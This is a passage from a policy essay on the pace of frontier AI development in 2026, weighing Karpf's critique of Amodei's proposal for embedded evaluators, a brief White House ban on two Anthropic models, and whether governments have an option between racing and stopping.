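If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, pacing within one country won't be enough, and an international agreement becomes more important. Racing would be no safer, and it would be the best choice only if no agreement could be reached and a slower American course would do more harm than a faster one.

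### Who should set the pace?

Even people who want a slower pace may not want AI companies to set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Amodei also wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and they face severe penalties if they refuse. An evaluator without that legal backing depends on the company's goodwill. Karpf also argues that pay could compromise the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so poorly paid evaluators would be tempted to apply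 there, while well-paid ones might depend on funders who had invested in the company. He thinks the result would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

This objection applies more strongly to the White House accord than to Amodei's full proposal. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed a law that would cover the whole industry. Karpf is still right to distrust voluntary monitoring, but that doesn't support accelerating AI. He writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, and he wants governments to regulate the industry more aggressively.

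### Does a third course exist?

The events of 2026 show that governments and companies can do something between racing and stopping, at least on a small scale. In June the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar notes that the White House had to use export-control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was still ahead of its rivals in September despite the short delay.

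Lifland's group thinks safety requires a slowdown that lasts for years, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible. The record of earlier restraint suggests that it would be difficult, and China could refuse. But Trump's refusal doesn't show that a slowdown is impossible, because refusing was his own decision.

The companies are in a different position, because they can't make that decision for him. If Washington won't limit the whole industry, Anthropic can't slow it down by itself, and it may reasonably worry that stopping alone would achieve little. It can still delay its own models, as Sacks invited it to do. To show that governments have no third option either, accelerationists would need stronger evidence, such as China rejecting a serious offer of a joint slowdown that both sides could verify. The steps the two countries agreed on in the autumn did not include such an offer.
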